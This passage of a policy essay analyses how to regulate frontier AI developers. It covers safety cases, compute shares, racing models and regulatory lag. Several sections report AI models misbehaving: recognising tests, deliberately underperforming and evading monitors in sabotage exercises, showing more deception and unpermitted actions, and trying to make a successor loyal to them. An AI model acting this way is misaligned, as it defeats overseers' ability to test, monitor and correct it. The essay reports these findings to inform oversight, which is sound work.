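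The Code also gives officials more evidence to check. Before a model goes on sale, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report in which it justifies its decision, lists conditions that would undermine that justification, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official reading the samples may notice that a test was too easy, which a summary would hide. After release, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than one already judged safe. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

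In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets both sets of rules. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, those it uses only internally. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond the rules, so the legal floor is lower than what the company already claims to do. Outside audits don't necessarily raise such a floor. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's plan for a federal law would test whether a company had followed the framework it wrote for itself.

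### Four rules that do not rely on the developer's plan

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, suggested rules that would leave developers less room to set their own standard. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options, which it calls tentative:

- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for published safety research
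- a bar on using recently trained models for AI research, so that a model might have to be nine months old
- a cap on assessed risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month

The government would start with the pause, then choose either the compute shares or the bar on recent models, and work towards the risk cap, which is the hardest to run well.

A pause is the simplest measure to enforce. A company might have to use all its computing power to run existing models for customers, so an inspector would only have to check that it was doing nothing else. The company could still stockpile training data before the pause began, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. A pause also doesn't require anyone to use the extra time for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to require a minimum amount, but an inspector would then have to decide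 what counts.

The 70% and 25% minimums would leave 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% spent on capability research. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the shares. They would also have to watch for sham customers, since another company could use a developer's model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

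How a safety minimum defines safety work can matter more than the percentage it requires. In August, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the compute cost at 20%. If monitoring counted towards the minimum, a company with similar costs might meet most of a 25% requirement without doing any more safety work, but if it didn't count, a company might cut back on monitoring to free up compute for research that did.

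The ban on using recent models for AI research would require auditors to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with that research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could do this with some practice. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The law would also need to define when a retrained model counts as new, because otherwise a company could keep improving a model that was officially nine months old.

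Requiring models to be nine months old before developers can use them for research has some benefits. The public would probably get new models before developers could use them this way, and AI systems would become able to sabotage the research later than they otherwise would. The rule is also stricter when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. But a developer could follow the rule and still use a model that was already capable of sabotage nine months ago.

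### Telling safety research from capability research

Much safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a tool that finds a model's mistakes can warn users or help to train a stronger model, and an auditor may not know which use the developer intends. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, partly for this reason and partly because most research is a mixture of the two.

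Compulsory publication is meant to remove the need to distinguish safety research from capability research. Developers would have to publish the results of everything they ran on the share of their computing power reserved for safety, along with nearly all the code. Auditors would only need to check that they had done so. A developer that used this share for capability research would pay for all of that research, and its competitors would benefit from the published results.

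Suppose a capability project costs 10 and is worth 15 to the developer if it stays secret, but only 3 if every competitor learns about it. The developer gains 5 if the project stays secret and loses 7 if it is published, so publication removes the reason to pass it off as safety research, provided the developer can save the 10 by doing nothing. Under a compulsory minimum, the developer has to spend the computing power on something, so it will compare the 3 with what it would gain from published safety research, which might be only 1. Publication removes most of the reward for disguised capability research, but that research may still be the better choice for the developer, and it would also speed up every competitor that read it.

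The main remaining protection is that outsiders could see that the work had little to do with safety. The AI Futures Project would also start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went into capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the system was producing real safety research.

Too much openness could make the research less useful, because researchers might avoid experiments on their company's best models so that they don't have to publish code that reveals how those models work. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Each exception brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace. Alternatively, the work could stay secret, and auditors could confirm its purpose and estimate how much any discoveries would improve the company's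 models.

Neither version guarantees that the research is any good. A company could publish a large number of dull experiments and meet its quota.

### When tests give the wrong answer

Rules on test results seem to avoid this difficulty because an inspector can examine the finished model without reviewing how the company built it. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a protected computer. Others measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies about its work.

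Both kinds can fail even if the developer is honest. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 9.5% chance of catching it. If the model recognises half the tasks as tests and behaves well on those, the chance falls to about 5%. If the same model performed a million tasks a day in real use, it would fail about 100 times a day.

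OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began to use it. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures. It paused access, wrote new tests and improved its monitoring before letting a limited group use the model again. The model would have met a legal standard based on the earlier tests.

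Inspectors might instead read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. A model that plans to cheat may write the plan there. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect such behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller safety document, which calls the decrease "substantial".

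When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get past them in sabotage exercises. Because these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, they show more about what it can do than what it is inclined to do. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model may also receive fewer flags because it is harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

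A regulator could set a minimum level of monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has called for an industry-wide standard. He and other safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors copying its design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Keeping reasoning readable may mean giving up an efficient design, which makes it a natural subject for a floor. But a developer could train a model to produce readable reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reaches its decisions.

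InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a similar, later proposal from OpenAI for shared capability limits. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the evidence for the first would centre on monitorability. OpenAI would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

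Perplexity takes few resources to measure, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more capable in other ways. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

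Failing an alignment test is usually more informative than passing one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed more deception and more acting without permission than in the previous model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A law can reasonably forbid releasing models that fail such tests, but treating every model that passes as safe is riskier.

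### Safety cases and the numbers in them

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case does not depend on any one test. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal for developers to use them to explain why a frontier model is safe enough to develop or release.

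A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't escape from its isolated computers, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff would then stop the run in time. The developer has to support each claim with evidence, and a reviewer looks for the weakest one. A regulator therefore doesn't need to know in advance which tests matter.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced its own safety cases.

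Turning a safety case into a probability takes a lot of judgement. Suppose each of the three safeguards in the example has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But a model capable enough to escape might also be capable enough to fool the monitors and the staff. If there is a 2% chance that the model can do all of this, the risk is at least 2%, or 20 times higher. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal that 2%, so somebody has to estimate it.

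Under the AI Futures Project's risk cap, several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 4%. The average is 1.7%, which exceeds a 1% cap. If the company persuades the third assessor to halve her estimate, the average falls to 1% without any change to the model.

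Experience can't settle who is right. Three companies would need to operate for more than eight years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that each company's risk is below 1% a month. Their models would change many times in those years, and even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and the cap reduces this to about 40%. A 1% monthly risk is very high by the standards of other industries. It is about 14,000 times the hourly risk that the American aviation regulator allows for catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight-hour, and the outcome would be far worse. Monthly risks also accumulate. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk, the combined chance of disaster is 42% over 18 months and 66% over three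 years, so a cap that slows development would have to become stricter the longer development took.

The AI Futures Project still thinks a well-run risk cap would be the best of its four options. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model, the company should stop using it. A risk cap rewards this response, while a compute share does not. A constant compute share also gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is less valuable.

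But companies would press assessors to lower their risk estimates, and a hostile government could press them to raise the estimate for a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove because every estimate is a matter of opinion. A required compute share is the same number for every company, and a false record of computing use is easier to expose. This is a good reason to keep some cruder rules even after a risk cap exists.

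### Who could do the checking

The shortage of independent evaluators affects most of these rules. The Institute for Security and Technology also finds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. Definitions may also take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents the law covers.

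The United States has only about five frontier AI developers, so the government could inspect them itself instead of building an industry of private auditors. This might be quicker, and the inspectors would not be paid by the companies they assess. The main obstacle is recruitment, because people with the right skills can earn much more at those companies.

Europe has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the chairs of the EU Code, who want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, which would mean roughly 7 to 20 officials per company. That might be enough to read the companies' reports closely, but probably not to repeat many of their tests.

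Checking different rules also takes different expertise. Inspectors checking a compute share need access to a company's records and some knowledge of data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough for this check if the penalties were harsh. Reviewers judging a safety case need enough expertise to write one themselves.

Common standards would make scarce inspectors more productive. OpenAI has argued that standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever defines the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. If legislators adopt such a body's standards, a public agency should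 have final authority over them.

### What a single project would still need to know

A merged project could do without most outside checks, because its managers would already have the logs, the models and the staff. They would have no regulator to mislead, although a team seeking approval for its model might still mislead them. Only an international project would need to satisfy outsiders, because its member states would want to verify one another's conduct.

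A single AI project would still need to know whether its models were safe. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company had to work out what evidence would be enough, even though it had no outside inspector to satisfy. A single project would have to do the same, and its tests would be just as easy for a model to recognise.

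The project could still stop on suspicion alone. A licensing law could give a regulator some of the same freedom by requiring the developer to prove safety. The regulator could then refuse a licence because the safety case was incomplete, without showing that the model was dangerous. A court could review whether the case was in fact incomplete, which is easier than deciding whether the model would cause a disaster. But if nobody can yet make a complete case for the most advanced systems, a regulator that applied this standard strictly would have to refuse them all, and licensing would amount to a pause.

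## Whether rivals race on what the floor leaves free

Even if the checks work and every developer does all the safety work the law requires, developers could still race on whatever the law leaves free. They could compete to win customers, hire researchers and release the next model first. A single project has no domestic rival, so it avoids this problem whether or not lawmakers foresaw it.

### When only some of the work counts

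In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a similar problem, in which an employer can measure only some of what it wants from its staff. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend more time on the tested skills and less on creative thinking, writing and speaking. In the main version of the model, the worker finds an hour of effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes into, and so moves hours to the tasks that pay best. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure some of the tasks well.

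An AI law that counts tests could have the same effect. A safety researcher might spend the week finishing required evaluations when she would otherwise have followed up an odd result that no rule covers.

An employer can also encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions are most useful when the task is hard to measure. An office worker on a fixed wage needs more rules about personal errands during working hours than a salesperson on commission, who loses money for each hour away. Careful alignment work is hard to measure, and it competes with capability research for computing power and staff. This is a reason to limit capability research rather than reward or punish developers for their safety results.

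In the model, it is also better to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones into separate jobs. The AI Futures Project's safety minimum would allow something like this, since a company could meet it by donating computing power to nonprofits that do safety research. Those nonprofits have no frontier model to rush to market.

### Fixed fares and emptier planes

American airlines competed this way for decades. Until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board approved fares on interstate routes and decided which airlines could fly them. Airlines on the same route charged essentially the same fare, so they competed on service, mainly by flying more often. Spreading the same number of passengers over more flights left more seats empty.

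GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the main regulated airlines filled between 52% and 59% of their coach seats each year from 1969 to 1974, while Pacific Southwest Airlines filled 72% of its seats in 1960–65. Pacific Southwest flew only within California, so the Board did not control it. An airline flies 39 empty seats for every 100 passengers when it fills 72% of its seats, and 82 when it fills 55%. GAO estimated that actual fares were between 22% and 52% higher than less regulated airlines would have charged.

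Empty seats explain only part of that difference, because the regulated airlines also fitted fewer seats into each plane. Even if the less regulated airlines had filled no more of their seats than the regulated ones did, actual fares would still have been 19% to 39% too high. The comparison relies heavily on one airline with busy routes. Airlines that flew within a single state often offered more flights as well as lower fares, so price competition did not always lead to a worse timetable.

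After deregulation, airlines filled roughly 60% to 65% of their seats, up from the low to mid-50s, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. It attributes much of the increase to networks built around hub airports, which the old route rules had prevented.

The airline case is good evidence that companies compete in other ways when a rule blocks their usual one, but it is only a rough guide to AI. The Board fixed fares, and price is one of the main things companies compete on. High fares also gave the airlines money to spend on extra flights. A safety floor fixes something few customers notice and costs the developer money, so it leaves the race for speed unchanged. Extra speed in AI could also do much more damage than half-empty flights.

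### What a month of delay has to achieve

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the race for speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers each divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers takeoff, the period from an AI that can automate AI engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stood to gain. If none occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it.

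Going slower lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes the world for longer to the dangerous models it already has. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra learning is usually larger than the harm from the longer exposure.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% risk. Let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard when all the developers take one more month. A racing developer accepts the extra month only if

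*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

while someone who controlled all the developers would accept it if *V* ≥ *r*. The symbols, with the values that Gan uses, are:

- *N*, the number of developers: 3
- *r*, the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of receiving profits a month later: 0.25%
- κ, which measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize: 0.075 per month, so that a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5
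- π, the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain (not the number 3.14): 0.5

The term *Nr* is then 0.75%, and κ(*N* − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing developer will therefore delay a month only if that cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points, 33 times the 0.25 points that would be enough under joint control. If the risk starts at 75%, a delay that just meets the racing developer's threshold would lower it to about 73%. Someone who controlled all three developers would delay a month to lower the risk by only 0.06 percentage points.

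To see why the two differ so much, suppose a month of delay by everyone would cut the hazard by 3 points. Under joint control, everyone would wait, because the 3 points are worth more than the 0.25 lost by waiting. A racing developer that waits alone cuts the hazard by only 1 point, because the other two carry on. It also loses 0.25 from later profits and 2.5 from a lower chance of winning the prize, so it does not wait. If all three waited together, nobody's chance of winning would change.

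The table shows where the developers end up when each spends 5% of its computing power on safety.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common speed rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common speed rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

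The speed rule in the bottom row does as well as joint control because Gan sets it at the share that maximises the developers' combined payoff, which a single owner would also choose. A legislature could set a stricter limit, since it can count harm to the public and a private owner has less reason to. But the best rule in the model nearly stops capability research for more than five years, and most of the benefit disappears if lawmakers would tolerate a delay of only one year.

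### What a safety minimum achieves

Gan then requires every developer to spend more of its computing power on safety and leaves each free to choose its own speed.

| Required safety share | Research share when developers race | Risk when developers race | Risk under the best common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4% |

Multiplying the safety share by five lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, a large improvement that still leaves the developers far from joint control, partly because they speed up. Once safety research has removed some of the danger, another month of delay prevents less harm, so a racing developer is less willing to wait.

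Most of the remaining risk, however, comes from developers continuing at a speed that was already too high for the extra safety research to keep up with. If they kept research at 50% while raising safety to 25%, Gan's equations imply a risk of about 46%. Speeding up adds about 8 points.

In Gan's model, a 25% safety share at every developer leaves about the same risk as reducing the number of developers from three to two. This comparison makes a merger look too safe, because the model keeps each developer's computing power unchanged when the number falls. Two merged companies would presumably pool their computers and might go faster.

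The extra research in the table replaces work for customers. At a 25% safety share, racing developers put the other 75% into capability research and serve no customers. Real companies need revenue, so they would speed up less. But this correction could at most bring the risk back down towards 46%.

A law could also close this gap by setting the customers' share. Under the AI Futures Project's suggested minimums for customers and safety, which leave 5% for capability research, Gan's equations imply a takeoff of 33 months and a risk of about 12%. If the safety research advanced capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, the takeoff would last 28 months and the risk would be about 19%. Together, these rules on effort act as a speed rule because they use up nearly all the computing power. Either minimum could limit speed on its own if it were high enough.

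In this model, a speed rule can match joint control, but a safety-effort rule can't unless it leaves developers little to race with. The White House Accord counts as a safety-effort rule. It does not restrict research shares, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, though its audits could still reduce the risk.

### When one developer slows down alone

Anthropic and OpenAI have each voluntarily held back some work. If one of Gan's three developers goes much further and cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the overall risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

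Most of that improvement comes from the careful developer's own restraint. Even if its rivals did not slow down at all, the risk would fall to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger would be nearly gone. How rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. They speed up when the prize is small compared with what each developer keeps anyway.

A more moderate limit gives a similar result. One developer that cuts its research to 10% achieves 30% of what the same limit on all developers would. A legal speed rule therefore loses much of its value if it does not cover even one or two frontier developers.

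Gan also finds that a promise by all three developers to keep to the best speed would fail, since each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion because their firms can watch one another and start racing again if a rival cheats. Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot retaliate.

### The prize and the shared danger

Racing developers are less patient than a single owner because each hopes to take the prize from the others and ignores the harm that its own speed does to them. Gan removes these two causes one at a time.

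If the prize no longer depended on speed, developers would put 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 12%. If they still raced for the prize but counted all the danger their research creates for the industry, they would put in 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. Each change alone removes much of the danger because racing for the prize and disregarding the danger to other developers strengthen each other. A developer that bears only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize.

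This gives some support to remedies that leave developers free to choose their speed. A pledge to share very large profits would reduce the prize for being first, and legal liability could make a developer pay for more of the danger it creates. But both results assume that the remedy works perfectly. No company could pay for disasters as large as those in the model, so liability would probably have less effect than the 33% figure suggests.

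### How much depends on the starting numbers

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example", and does not estimate how dangerous AI is. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. The 8.25% is therefore the value that would explain a race at that speed, and nobody has measured it in the behaviour of real companies.

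The value of delay is largely an assumption too. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety researchers learned nothing useful from the extra time, slower development would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and neither racing developers nor a single owner would slow down. Someone who thinks alignment research makes little progress until stronger models exist should expect less from both a speed rule and a merger.

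When Gan starts from a 25% risk at full speed, the same pattern appears with smaller differences:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard cut that a racing developer requires from a month of delay | 8.25% | 1.7% |
| Hazard cut that joint control requires | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Research share under the best common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Risk under the best common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
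| Research share if the prize did not depend on speed | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if developers counted all the danger | 3.1% | 3.1% |

A common speed rule then removes 21 points of risk instead of 69, so its drawbacks must be smaller for it to be worth having. The prize also accounts for less of the difference between racing and the common rule, falling from about 65% in the 75% case to 44% in the 25% case. These shares are averages over the two possible orders of removing the forces.

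Developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed if the risk from a full-speed takeoff were below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

The model requires each developer to keep the same research share throughout, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with a merger. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the progress towards superhuman AI, which a full-speed takeoff covers in its last three months. A single project could move quickly at first and save its delay for the second half. A law that fixed one research share for the whole period would waste much of its delay on weaker AI systems. A speed rule would have to become stricter as AI systems improved to match a well-run project, and Gan does not test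 whether a legislature or regulator could manage that.

The table also leaves out foreign rivals. A country that slowed its own developers for 69 months while others continued would probably not get the result shown.

### Publishing capability research

Gan finds one way to slow developers to the joint pace without imposing a speed limit. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, so hurrying would not improve a developer's chance of the prize. All developers would share equally in the benefits and dangers of each developer's research, so each would speed up only when doing so was good for the group.

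This differs from publishing safety research, which makes it less attractive to disguise capability work as safety work but leaves real capability work secret. It also differs from today's open-weight releases, where a developer may have used a model privately for months before publishing it and can keep the training methods secret.

Even a short delay before publication would bring back part of the race. Secret research would do the same, so the rule would need inspectors who could find it. Published discoveries would also reach foreign developers and criminals, whom the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends that all AI research be made public only under an international agreement. While the United States acts alone, the project would require publication only of safety research.

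### What a speed rule leaves free

Developers can also keep racing under a speed rule. If the rule limits the share of computing power that goes into research, they can still build more data centres, hire better researchers and find more efficient methods. Gan's model does not include this response, because computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

The model's equations can still be used to estimate how much such a race might matter. Limiting every developer to 5% of its computing power for capability research leaves a 40% risk. If every developer responded by doubling its computing power, 5% of the new total would equal 10% of the old one, and the risk would rise to 52%. A limit on the absolute amount of computing power used for this research would prevent that, though developers could still use it more efficiently.

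To deal with efficiency gains, the AI Futures Project would have the government test companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and raise the minimum shares if capabilities were advancing too quickly. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single number. Testing would give companies a reason to make their models do badly. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could often detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by having AI auditors review the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

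### Models that developers use before release

Internal use of AI models is probably the most important activity that floors leave largely unrestricted. A licence that covers only releases delays customers' access but may not slow research.

Suppose a developer takes six months to build each model with the help of the previous one, and a licence requires three months of testing before release. If the developer can use an unlicensed model for its own research, it starts on the next one immediately. After 18 months it has built three models, and the public has received two. If the licence also covers internal use, each model has to pass its tests before it can help build the next, and the third is not ready until month 24. A licence that covers only release therefore widens the gap between the company's models and the public's without slowing development. While the developer waits for permission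 to sell a model, it could even do research on the computers that would otherwise serve customers.

Existing rules cover developers' internal use of their AI systems unevenly. California's SB 53 requires only summaries of the risks from internal use, while the European Code of Practice holds each signatory to criteria it sets for itself. Neither limits the share of computing power that developers put into capability research.

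The American proposals also differ in whether they restrict internal use. Amodei's would block only deployment. Suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act could stop internal use as well, but the government might not know enough about an unreleased model to identify a danger that would justify an order. The AI Futures Project's ban on using recently trained models for AI research addresses internal use most directly.

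Regulators could begin by collecting information, which is less disruptive than setting a limit. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies tell the public or trusted outsiders how they divide their computing power, which safety incidents they have had, and whether they trained a model to appear safer than it is. It says many companies have begun to share some of this with METR for a report on frontier risk. It also recommends a trial of a safety minimum between 5% and 20%. Combined with figures on internal computing use, the trial could show whether companies make room for the extra safety work by cutting capability research or by cutting what they offer customers.

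## Whether rules can keep pace with frontier AI

A trial protects people only after a legislature acts on its results. Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a technology and the enforcement of a rule that addresses it. In that time, somebody must notice the change, a legislature must pass a law, experts must write standards for how companies comply, and an agency must start enforcing them. Some of these steps can overlap, so the lag may be shorter than their combined length.

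### The European timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the Parliament added its own in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

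| Part of the lag | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Council's position, December 2022 | Original proposal, April 2021 |
| Legislating | In force August 2024 | In force August 2024 |
| Writing standards | Voluntary Code of Practice in 2025; no request for formal standards by October 2026 | Request in May 2023; first standard in October 2026 |
| Enforcing | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

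The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models 63 months after it proposed the Act, and 44 months after the Council first wrote such models into the text. For the last 12 of those months, the rules applied to developers, but the Commission could not fine them for violations. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, require changes and impose fines.

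The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control a safety component in a lift, were due to start applying in August 2026. That June, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the proposal for the postponement to November 2025, so amending the law took only about seven months. A legislature can evidently act quickly, at least when it is giving companies more time.

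Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says that in May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first standard took 41 months, two months longer than the Act took from proposal to entry into force. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), companies that follow this standard are presumed to comply with one article of the Act, on quality management. In a presentation published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies cited the technical difficulty, the need for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before.

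The European Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

American states have passed narrower laws more quickly, but their more demanding duties can still take years to begin. Illinois passed its frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026, but the audits it requires do not begin until 2028.

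### How far AI could advance during the lag

One common measure of AI capability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> during a lag of *L* months.

If the length of the tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 512 in three years. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 35. Suppose models can do tasks that take a person one hour when a legislature starts work on a bill. Three years later, they could do tasks that take a person about 13 working weeks at the faster rate, or a little less than one working week at the slower rate. Over the 44 months that the EU took to regulate general-purpose models, the factors would be about 2,000 and 78.

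Current measurements leave the doubling time uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated it at 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. At 89 days, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 5,000 in three years. METR considers its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks cannot properly test the strongest models. The trend could also slow before a new law takes effect.

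Task length also doesn't measure danger, so a model that can do tasks 512 times as long is not necessarily 512 times as dangerous. Some rules also depend very little on what models can do. Whistleblower protections, for example, should remain useful as models improve. A rule that lists particular tests or sets a numerical threshold is more likely to become outdated.

### How a fixed threshold ages

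Many AI laws apply to a model based on how much computing power was used to train it. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's. These thresholds are meant to catch dangerous models and spare small companies, but they get worse at both as AI advances.

Suppose that when the law passes, training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations and costs $50 million. Assume, using invented rates, that better methods halve the computing power needed every year and that the price of computing halves every two years.

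| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the dangerous ability | Cost of training a model with that ability | Cost of a training run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $18 million | $35 million |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $6 million | $25 million |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2 million | $18 million |

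No single threshold for computing power can cover every dangerous model and exempt every small company for long. After three years, a developer can build the same dangerous model with an eighth of the computing power at which the law applies. The regulator could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover companies that can spend only $2 million on a training run.

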